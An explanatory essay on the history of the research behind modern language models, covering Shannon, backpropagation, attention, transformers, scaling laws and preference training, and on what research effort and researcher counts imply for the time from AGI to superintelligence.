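# The Research Behind Modern AI and What It Implies About the Step from AGI to Superintelligence

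## The question and the terms it needs

Present-day artificial intelligence (AI), especially the large language models that write text and computer code, came out of about eighty years of research by many thousands of people. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters call the passage from AGI to ASI "takeoff", and their estimates of how long it would take range from a few months to many decades.

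The history of AI offers one way to estimate the step from AGI to superintelligence. AI took decades and many thousands of researchers to reach its present level, and the step to superintelligence looks no smaller, so it may take a comparable effort. Whether it would also take comparable time is a separate question, because a field can get through decades' worth of effort in months if enough researchers, human or artificial, can work on it in parallel.

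Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that most of today's disagreement about the dangers of AI stems from disagreement about takeoff. Some people expect superintelligence within months of AI that fully automates AI research, followed by centuries' worth of new physical technology within months or even days. Sceptics expect AI scientists to make research modestly faster, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

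### Where AGI starts and superintelligence starts

Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" has a settled meaning, and small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median date was 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every human occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike to an outsider.

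Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which humans they use as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the standard at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten cognitive domains taken from the psychology of intelligence, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters at AI Futures Project, uses an even stricter definition, requiring a system to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

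The choice of definition determines what counts as part of takeoff. Takeoff measured from the median human includes the climb to the top expert, which the AI Futures definition places before takeoff. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast of only a few years.

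The definition of ASI also varies. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of people. In their example, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The example limits the experts to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

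AI Futures Project compares ASI with individuals instead. Its forecasters take the gap between the median professional and the best one, and place ASI above the best by twice that gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks. They measure the gap in standard deviations, so if the best person in a field stands four standard deviations above the median, an ASI stands at twelve. Suppose that the best researcher is worth four median ones, and that worth multiplies at a steady rate as skill rises. The AI would then be worth sixteen of the best. (To keep small professions from distorting the comparison, the forecasters imagine that everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job.)

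The two tests measure different things, so it isn't obvious which is harder to pass. A large enough group of AGI copies might pass the DeepMind test even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that millions or billions of copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. But they also say nobody yet knows how much near-identical systems would gain from working together, as varied groups of humans do. The AI Futures test concerns the quality of the work, so extra copies count only if they help produce a better system. Superintelligence could therefore come largely from chips, electricity and good organisation under the DeepMind test, but under the AI Futures test it requires finding out how to build a better mind.

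### Hardware, spending and algorithms

AI systems improve through three inputs. Hardware gets better, so a dollar buys more computation. Developers spend more on computation. Researchers improve the algorithms, the methods by which a system learns and runs. This third input is called algorithmic progress, and it lets the same computing power produce a more capable system.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that, each year, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of roughly 1.5, spending by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The first two multiply to give a developer 3.75 times as much computation as last year. Since better algorithms also let each unit of computation do what three did a year ago, the developer can build what would have taken 11.25 times last year's computation with last year's methods. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better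 algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues round its growth down to about 10 times a year.

A worked case gives a feel for the numbers. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, estimates that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. That gap lies before AGI, but it will serve as a measuring rod. With all three inputs growing at the DeepMind rates, developers would cross it in a little under four years. If spending stopped growing, they would need about six. If hardware stood still as well, so that only algorithms improved, they would need more than eight. (Davidson's own simulation, in which investment rises along the way, has a median of three.)

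Forecasters of a very fast takeoff care most about the last of these cases, better algorithms on fixed hardware, but the arithmetic is also shakiest there. Multiplying the factors assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same proportion whatever the computing budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from test scores, makes that assumption in its main model and leaves the alternative to future work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds evidence against it: developers at the frontier of computing power have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models have seen gains closer to those from hardware. If the assumption is wrong, algorithms might improve much more slowly once computing power stopped growing, and eight years would be too optimistic.

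*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute also grows. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme case, this formula holds only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until compute increases. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. The paper also offers a milder reading of the evidence, in which researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because computing power was growing, and might find other kinds if it stopped growing.

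Another weakness of effective compute as a unit is that we need a test to decide when two systems are equally capable before we can say that a new method is worth three times the computation. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this, and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The figure of 10 times a year is good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but not for an argument that depends on the difference between 8 and 12.

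### Calendar years, researcher-years and advances

"How long did it take?" can refer to at least three things: calendar time, effort, or the number of distinct advances. Researchers count effort in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one researcher working for one year. A field's research stock is the total effort spent on it up to a given date. A distinct advance is a new idea or method that the result required.

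Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step needs 100,000 researcher-years. A field of 10,000 people would take ten years. A million AI researchers, each working at human speed, would take about five weeks if the work divided perfectly, although the total effort is the same. Real work does not divide perfectly, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier publication of AI Futures Project, guess that thirty times as many researchers working in parallel would make AI research only about three times as fast.

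The same distinction applies to past research. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the research stock in years of work at the 2025 rate. By their quick estimate, all the research up to the point where AI matches the median researcher at a leading AI company (early 2027 in their scenario) comes to about ten such years, far fewer than the eighty calendar years that some arguments start from. The estimate is crude, but the number is low because few people worked in the field for most of its history, so the early decades add little to the total.

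Their forecast shows an even wider split. They measure each step in human-only years, the time it would take if only humans did the research and their number and hardware stayed fixed. Their median for the last stretch, from an AI vastly better than the best human researchers to full superintelligence, is 95 human-only years. With the AI doing the research, their median for the same stretch is about two months of calendar time. Neither number is very reliable. The 80% range on the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the group's later model has a slower median takeoff. But the two medians are consistent, and seeing only one would mislead a reader about what these forecasters think.

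The number of advances needed is a separate measure from effort or time, since a breakthrough may take one person a summer or a whole field a decade. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes a prediction that AGI is "one or two more big breakthroughs" away, along the lines of better memory, better long-term planning and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training has ended). Such a number also depends on what qualifies as one advance. Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning as an evolution of present methods, which large teams already pursue, and reserve "paradigm shift" for wholly new designs or ways of training. They consider such shifts close to impossible to predict. Any figure for the number of advances between AGI and superintelligence is therefore a guess about ideas that nobody has had yet.

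### The inference from past to future

With these terms the argument from history needs four premises:

1. AI took decades and many thousands of researchers to reach its present level.
2. Research set that pace: the field advanced as fast as people found new ideas, and was not mainly waiting for better hardware.
3. The step from AGI to superintelligence needs about as much new research as the path to present AI did.
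4. After AGI, research will go forward at about the pace at which humans have carried it out.

The first three together support the claim about effort, but the conclusion that the step would take decades also requires the fourth. The first is the least controversial, though it must carefully distinguish years from researcher-years. The third depends heavily on the definitions, because a fleet of copies that outworks a large company may require far less new research than a system that surpasses the best expert by as much as AI Futures Project's definition requires.

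Four views of the matter part company over these premises.

- The view that superintelligence needs further scientific advances rejects none of them in its strictest form, and draws its support for premise 3 from obstacles such as those that Genewein and colleagues list, among them the possibility that present methods cannot get there at all.
- The view that hardware set the pace rejects premise 2, holding that the important ideas came early or came easily and then waited for machines fast enough to use them.
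- The view that automated researchers would shorten the decades rejects premise 4, since AGI could itself do the research, and Cotra expects AI to supply the equivalent of millions of researchers where thousands work today.
- The view that few ideas separate AGI from superintelligence rejects premise 3, on the ground that most of the hard discoveries come before AGI.

A person can hold more than one of these views, and rejecting a premise does not make takeoff short. If hardware determined the speed of progress in the past and still does, the step to superintelligence will take as long as building the chips and power stations, which could be years even if the research were finished on the first day.

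## The advances behind modern AI and how long they took

A large language model repeatedly predicts what is likely to come next in a stretch of text. Its oldest parts date from the 1940s and its newest from the 2020s, and many of them were first developed to solve other problems.

### The parts of a language model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in a 1948 paper that simple statistics could predict English text from the preceding words. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, Shannon's paper also established entropy as a way to score such predictions, and today's measures descend from it. If the model gave probability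 p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and zero for a probability of one. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text.

Modern AI computes with artificial neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described on-off neurons in 1943 and showed that networks of them could compute logical expressions, but a person had to choose the connections. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which he described in a report in 1957 and in a journal in 1958, learned weights from examples, but only in its last layer. Rosenblatt set the earlier connections at random and left them fixed. Backpropagation, the method that trains all the layers together,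 came later and has a complicated history.

Tokens reach the neurons as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model learns these numbers too, so words with related uses end up with similar vectors. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a small network on the family trees of 24 people. Each person was a separate input, and the network had to represent that person's identity with six neurons. Some of the six came to stand for nationality, generation or branch of the family, though the data didn't label any of these. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used learned vectors for next-word prediction in 2003. Ten years later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a program that learned vectors with little enough computation to train on billions of words.

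Attention lets the model draw on other parts of the text as it processes a token. In "the key would not turn because it was bent", the vector for "it" should include information from "key". The model scores how well each available token matches the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2014 for machine translation, where earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into a single fixed-length vector. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer, which dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier designs and used attention instead to relate the tokens. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

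A current model stacks dozens of such layers, and the training signal has to get through all of them. If each layer passed on nine-tenths of it, a hundred layers would pass on less than one part in 30,000. Residual connections give the signal a direct route by adding each layer's result to its input (y = x + f(x)) instead of replacing the input. They came from image recognition research in 2015. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) dates Highway Net, from Schmidhuber's own group, to May of that year and ResNet, a simpler design from Microsoft, to December.

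The other parts concern how to train the model. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction penalty falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computation grow. These scaling laws let developers estimate from small training runs how well a large one will do. Kaplan's group advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022, finding that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the size of the model. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and had used about as much computation.

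A model fresh from this training continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had used human preferences to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played video games. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behavior, a second network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward in training. OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

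The newest advance is reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a forerunner in 2022, in which a model was retrained on its own explanations that had reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this type, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a comparable model in January 2025. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, the later stages of training had begun to match and exceed the initial training on text in the amount of computation used.

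### Chips, text and labelled pictures

None of this would run on the computers of 1948. Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon, date from 1958 and 1959. Programmable graphics chips (GPUs) were developed for video games. They do the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and a layer of neurons needs much the same kind of calculation. Schmidhuber credits Jung and Oh with the first use of GPUs for shallow neural networks, in 2004. In 2007 Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, released software that made them much easier to program for other purposes. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group used GPUs to set a record on a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits.

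Text was scarce for decades. IBM's 1988 translation program, Candide, learned from Canadian parliamentary records, which MIT FutureTech describes as just large enough for a model that counts short runs of words. The internet ended the shortage, but only after computers had become cheap enough for ordinary people to own and write on. Scanned books also depended on hardware, because turning page images into text takes character recognition, itself a form of AI. OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

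ImageNet is the exception in this list, because AI researchers built it for AI. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released it in 2009 after paying online workers to label millions of photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network named AlexNet on about 1.2 million of these photographs, using two graphics chips, and won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Most of the field turned to neural networks in the following years.

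Apart from ImageNet, the chips and data behind modern AI came from chip engineers, whose work gamers' spending helped fund, and from people writing web pages. No count of AI researchers includes this work, so the history of AI research understates how much work modern AI required. But the step to superintelligence would start with the chips and text already in place, so this work may not need to be repeated unless the step requires a new resource.

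### How long the ideas waited

The table below gives the year each idea was first published in roughly its modern form and the year of its first decisive use, meaning the first system that persuaded most of the field. Both columns involve judgement.

| Advance | First statement | First decisive use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | 1943, McCulloch and Pitts | 2012, AlexNet | 69 |
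| Next-token prediction | 1948, Shannon | 2020, GPT-3 | 72 |
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa | 2012, AlexNet | 42 |
| Learned word vectors | 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues | 2013, word2vec | 27 |
| Attention | 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues | 2016, Google Translate | 2 |
| Residual connections | 2015, Highway Net | 2015, ResNet | 0 |
| Transformer | 2017, Vaswani and colleagues | 2018, Google's BERT | 1 |
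| Training on human preferences | 2017, Christiano and colleagues | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 |
| Scaling laws | 2020, Kaplan and colleagues | 2020, GPT-3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2022, Zelikman and colleagues | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | 2 |

The mean lag is 22 years and the median is 3.5, but neither is typical, since no lag falls between 5 and 27 years. The lag was 27 to 72 years for the four ideas from before 1990 and at most five years for the six from 2014 onwards.

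The field probably puts ideas to use faster than it once did, because by 2014 fast chips, large datasets and rich companies were already in place. But the table exaggerates the change, because it includes an idea only after a successful system has used it. An idea first published in 2014 could show a lag of at most twelve years by 2026, and none of the four older ideas would have qualified within twelve years of publication. If an idea from a 2016 paper turns out to be essential in 2050, the table omits it and its 34-year lag. The table also omits every idea that led nowhere, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures researchers went through for each success.

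The dates are open to dispute. Schmidhuber traces a form of the transformer to networks he published in March 1991, and the roots of residual connections to work in his group that June. Using those dates would raise the median from 3.5 years to 25.5. One could also choose earlier dates for the second column. Candide used word prediction in 1988, researchers used backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes in 1989, and one could call the 1986 paper the decisive use of backpropagation. With those three changes, the mean falls to about 14 years and the median does not change.

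Schmidhuber writes that he considers it his duty to document this history "even if that seems to imply a conflict of interest". Six sections of it cover February 1990 to June 1991 and deal mainly with work by him and his students. He also dates the start of neural networks to around 1800, because the method of least squares is mathematically identical to a linear network. But the method's inventors weren't building a learning machine. Such early dates show when an idea was within reach, but they are a poor guide to when researchers had it in a form they could build on, which is what matters for estimating how long research takes.

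Still, the histories Schmidhuber attacks do leave things out. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, a short teaching timeline, covers 1943 to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of simple perceptrons, and then skips to the revival of 1986. By Schmidhuber's account, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had working methods for training networks of many layers in Soviet Ukraine by 1965, and an eight-layer network followed by 1971. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers at once in 1967. So part of the long delay in the older rows came from news travelling slowly between countries and disciplines.

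### Backpropagation and its many inventors

Backpropagation calculates, for each weight in a network, whether raising it a little would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much. For example, in a chain of two weights with an input of 1, the first weight, 0.5, multiplies the input to give 0.5, and the second, 2, multiplies that to give an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the error, usually measured as half the squared difference, is 2.

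The calculation then runs backwards. At the current output, the error changes at a rate of −2 as the output rises. The second weight multiplies 0.5, so the rate for that weight is −2 × 0.5 = −1. The first weight affects the output through the second, so its rate is −2 × 2 × 1 = −4. Moving each weight by a tenth of its rate, in the direction that lowers the error, changes the first to 0.9 and the second to 2.1. The output is now 1.89 and the error is about 0.62.

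The method matters because it takes little computation. The alternative of nudging each weight separately and running the network again takes n + 1 runs for n weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe's observation that, with care, getting all the rates usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the calculation itself, however many variables there are. The exact multiple depends on the calculation and the machine, but a network with a billion weights could not be trained if each weight needed its own run.

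Researchers invented backpropagation repeatedly. Control engineers used a precursor in 1960 to plan flight paths. Griewank reports that Gerardi Ostrowski used the method in the mid-1960s for models of chemical processes, and that a group working on electronic circuits found it in the same decade. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 while looking for a way to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Bert Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 through work on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, a year after the paper that made it famous.

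Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation in the early 1970s, wrote a thesis on it in 1974 and published an application to neural networks in 1982. David Rumelhart found it independently at about that time. Rumelhart and colleagues name David Parker and Yann Le Cun as independent discoverers of variants. Their paper has four references and cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

Many people had found the method before 1986, but it did little for AI until then, partly because of how it was published. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and didn't present them as an efficient way to compute rates of change. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

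A second obstacle was the type of neuron. Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating errors" in 1962, but his neurons switched abruptly between off and on. A small change to a weight usually made no difference to such a neuron's output, so there was no rate of change to pass backwards. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years trying to train two layers of similar neurons, then gave up. Neurons whose output rises smoothly solved the problem, and they didn't require a new machine.

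Researchers also doubted that the method could work. It improves the weights step by step, so it can stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although much better settings exist. Hinton raised this objection when Rumelhart first described the method to him. By 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had found in practice that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, and that adding a few connections usually let them avoid the problem.

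Hardware is a weak explanation for the delay up to 1986, although it had improved. Schmidhuber estimates that computation became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Memory also mattered, because the method has to store the intermediate results of the forward calculation for use in the backward one. But one of the 1986 paper's two main demonstrations was a small network that learned to recognise symmetrical patterns. It had six inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and it went through 64 patterns 1,425 times. That takes roughly ten million arithmetic steps, which an IBM 7094, the 1960s machine that Helsinki's computer scientists used for heavy jobs, could have done in minutes.

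The delay after 1986 was different because it came mostly from a lack of computing power and labelled data. Researchers could train shallow networks but struggled with deep ones, and before 2010 many thought that deep networks needed a separate preparatory stage of training. Dan Ciresan and others in Schmidhuber's group then showed that plain backpropagation was enough for important tasks when run on graphics chips. Their networks won several image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012, and AlexNet's win on ImageNet completed the shift in opinion.

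The case therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about what set the pace. From 1970 to 1986 the field lacked a smooth neuron, a convincing demonstration and good communication between disciplines, and from 1986 to 2012 it was short mainly of chips and data. The repeated discoveries also suggest that losing any one inventor would have made little difference to the timing. The delay came from waiting for somebody to see what the method was good for and then show it to people who were ready to act on it.

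### A few breakthroughs or many small steps

The table has ten rows, but the number means little. The transformer combines attention, residual connections and several other devices, so one author could count it once and another six times. Sources also disagree about how AI advances. If Anyone Builds It's *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a series of barriers that new designs overcame: AlexNet for pictures, AlphaGo and AlphaZero for board games, and the transformer for language. MIT FutureTech also describes progress in terms of essential ideas, but holds that many of them existed by the 1960s.

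Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement in algorithms over the past decade largely to "many incremental changes that stack up", rather than to a small number of breakthroughs like the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, however, found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that it could explain came from the transformer replacing older recurrent networks.

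The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Small gains multiply, so thirty changes that each improve efficiency by 10% add up to a seventeenfold improvement, yet a list of breakthroughs would include none of them. But these changes refine an existing design, and no number of refinements to Rosenblatt's fixed first layer would have made it learn. An efficiency measure compares how much computation two methods need for the same result, so it is a poor way to measure the importance of an idea without which there would be no result.

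Whether the remaining progress requires many small improvements or a missing central idea matters for takeoff. Small improvements are easy to divide among a thousand researchers, or a thousand copies of an AI researcher, and forecasters can extrapolate the total. It is harder to predict when someone will find a missing central idea, because nobody knows which experiment would reveal it. The history of backpropagation suggests that having more researchers helps even then, since a dozen people with different training came upon it. It also suggests that researchers in a field can have such an idea for years without noticing.

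### What researchers say is missing

Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that the current approach is not enough to reach human-level AGI. The gaps researchers name most often are continual learning, long-term memory, reliable decisions over long tasks, and data efficiency. Nobody has a comparable list of gaps between AGI and superintelligence.

Current models lack continual learning because developers normally freeze the weights before release. A model can use what a customer explains only while the explanation stays in its context window, the text it can process at one time. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers could retrain a model on each new fact, but new training tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

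Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried such retraining in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study notes on it and retrained on the notes. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after retraining on the passage alone. But as it retrained on more passages, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

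Developers have had more success with memory outside the weights. The model, or software around it, saves notes and documents and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Genewein and colleagues note that some people already call this continual learning in the widest sense, so whether the gap is closing depends partly on the definition. A person with excellent notes can do a great deal, but looking up how to do something is not the same as having the skill. Other developers are trying to enlarge the context window. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. With newer designs such as Mamba, the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

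The evidence on how well AI systems handle long tasks has changed quickly. In July 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* gave the video game Pokémon as an example of what AI systems struggled with, because it requires long-term memory and consistent planning. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues mentioned an AI system that translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Automatic tests make this kind of task easier, though, because they can show at each step whether the new version works. Genewein and colleagues still list robust decision-making in interactive environments as a weakness, but the tests they cite for it are from 2025.

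Data efficiency is how much a system learns from each example. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Genewein and colleagues think that a large gain in data efficiency might require a paradigm shift, such as a different kind of neuron or training. They expect that developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by having models generate their own practice data, in simulations and in the real world. The extra data would not by itself reduce the number of examples a model needs.

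## How many researchers it took

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 funding request, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. The planned work added up to less than two researcher-years. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest annual conferences on machine learning, had about 26,000 registrants.

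No single data series covers the whole period, but several shorter ones show how quickly the field grew. The growth rate matters more than the exact headcount for estimating the research stock.

### The two AI winters

The field grew unevenly and went through two "AI winters", when funders lost confidence and money became scarce. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government cut most of its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for Britain's research council, after which most British universities lost their AI funding. The US military's research agency, the field's main funder, turned to projects with direct military uses. By 1974 it had cancelled speech recognition work at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

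Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. Japan started a large national project in 1982, and the United States and Britain responded with their own. In the mid-1980s the biggest AI conferences drew more than 5,000 people, many of them from companies. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, the US military cut its AI spending again, and the conferences shrank sharply. Attendance at NeurIPS did not reach 5,000 until 2016.

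Research continued through both AI winters, partly under other names. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) found that the number of people publishing in computer science as a whole kept growing, and grew especially fast in the late 1980s, as the second winter began. NeurIPS started in 1987. So the winters were worse for work labelled AI than for the wider field that modern AI drew on. Still, a decade in that period contained far less AI research than a recent one.

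### What the recent counts include

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 102,000 AI publications in English in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Its definition is broad, and the software that sorts papers by topic assigns 41% of all computer science publications to AI. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found only 2,085 AI articles in 2017, about a fiftieth of Stanford's count for 2013. At the other extreme, *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) found 2.7 million papers with at least one of 594 AI terms in the title or abstract.

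Counts of people vary as much. Stanford HAI also reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries it covers have about 523,000 in total, and roughly 194,000 of them have doctorates. The total excludes China, which published more AI papers than any other country in 2024, and it includes people who released a dataset or a model without writing a paper.

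Most people in such totals do not work on AI full time. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) looked at neuroscience authors with at least three papers. About 188,000 of them had published something related to AI, but only 5,400 had AI-related work as half or more of their papers. Counting the first group instead of the second makes the headcount about 35 times larger.

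Conferences keep more consistent records. NeurIPS (2025) reports attendance of 1,354 in 2010 and about 26,382 in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 101,120 attendances across 16 AI conferences in 2025. That total counts someone who goes to three of them three times, and it includes recruiters sent by companies as well as researchers.

The people who review the papers are a smaller group, and closer to what most of us mean by a researcher. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that ICLR, another of the largest conferences, had 18,054 in 2026 according to its review retrospective and 21,674 according to its fact sheet. Reviewer numbers also depend on recruitment. ICLR's roster doubled between 2024 and 2025 while submissions rose by 60%, according to the figures in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

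Submissions have grown fastest of all, but they are becoming a poor measure of human effort. ICLR received about 490 in 2017 and 19,525 in 2026, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) predicts more than 60,000 for the 2027 conference. The number of researchers can't have tripled in a year. Authors often send rejected papers to the next conference, and *Rejoinder* (2026), by organisers of the ICML conference, attributes part of the growth in submissions to researchers' use of AI. Over a longer period, the number of papers seems to follow the number of researchers more closely. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of publishing authors explains nearly all the growth in papers.

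All these counts cover the leading AI companies poorly. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's report, companies built 87 on their own and universities built one, yet companies wrote only 11% of the 2024 publications of known origin, compared with 68% for universities. The companies seldom publish the size of their research staff, but author lists give some indication. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, and Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models has more than 3,000, though such lists include many people who aren't researchers. A count of only the people who built the most capable models would therefore be in the thousands, compared with hundreds of thousands for everyone who has published on AI.

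The best unit would be full-time equivalents, in which two people who each spend half their time on AI count as one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, a small subfield, including 500 in non-technical work. For AI as a whole, the share of time each person spends on research has to be a guess.

### From yearly effort to a total

If research effort has always grown by 20% a year, the stock of past research has also grown by 20% a year. Each year's effort adds that 20%, so the stock equals five years of work at the present rate.

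If research effort is now E researcher-years per year and has grown at a continuous rate g, then t years ago it was E × e^(−gt), and the total over all past years is E ÷ g. At 10% growth, that total equals ten years of work at today's rate. Half of it was done in the last 0.69 ÷ g years, which is about seven years at 10% growth and three and a half at 20%.

The table applies the formula to six series. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that accepted NeurIPS papers rose from fewer than 100 in 1987 to about 4,500 in 2024, while the average number of authors per paper roughly tripled. Multiplying these two increases gives the growth in author places. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found 194 distinct AI authors in its dataset for 2000 and nearly 54,000 for 2019. The early figure for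 NeurIPS submissions, 9,467 in 2020, comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Series | Period | Continuous growth per year | Whole past, in years at the latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 8% | 12 |
| Author places on accepted NeurIPS papers | 1987–2024 | 13% | 7.5 |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 16% | 6 |
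| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 20% | 5 |
| Distinct AI authors in one dataset | 2000–2019 | 30% | 3.4 |
| ICLR submissions | 2017–2026 | 41% | 2.4 |

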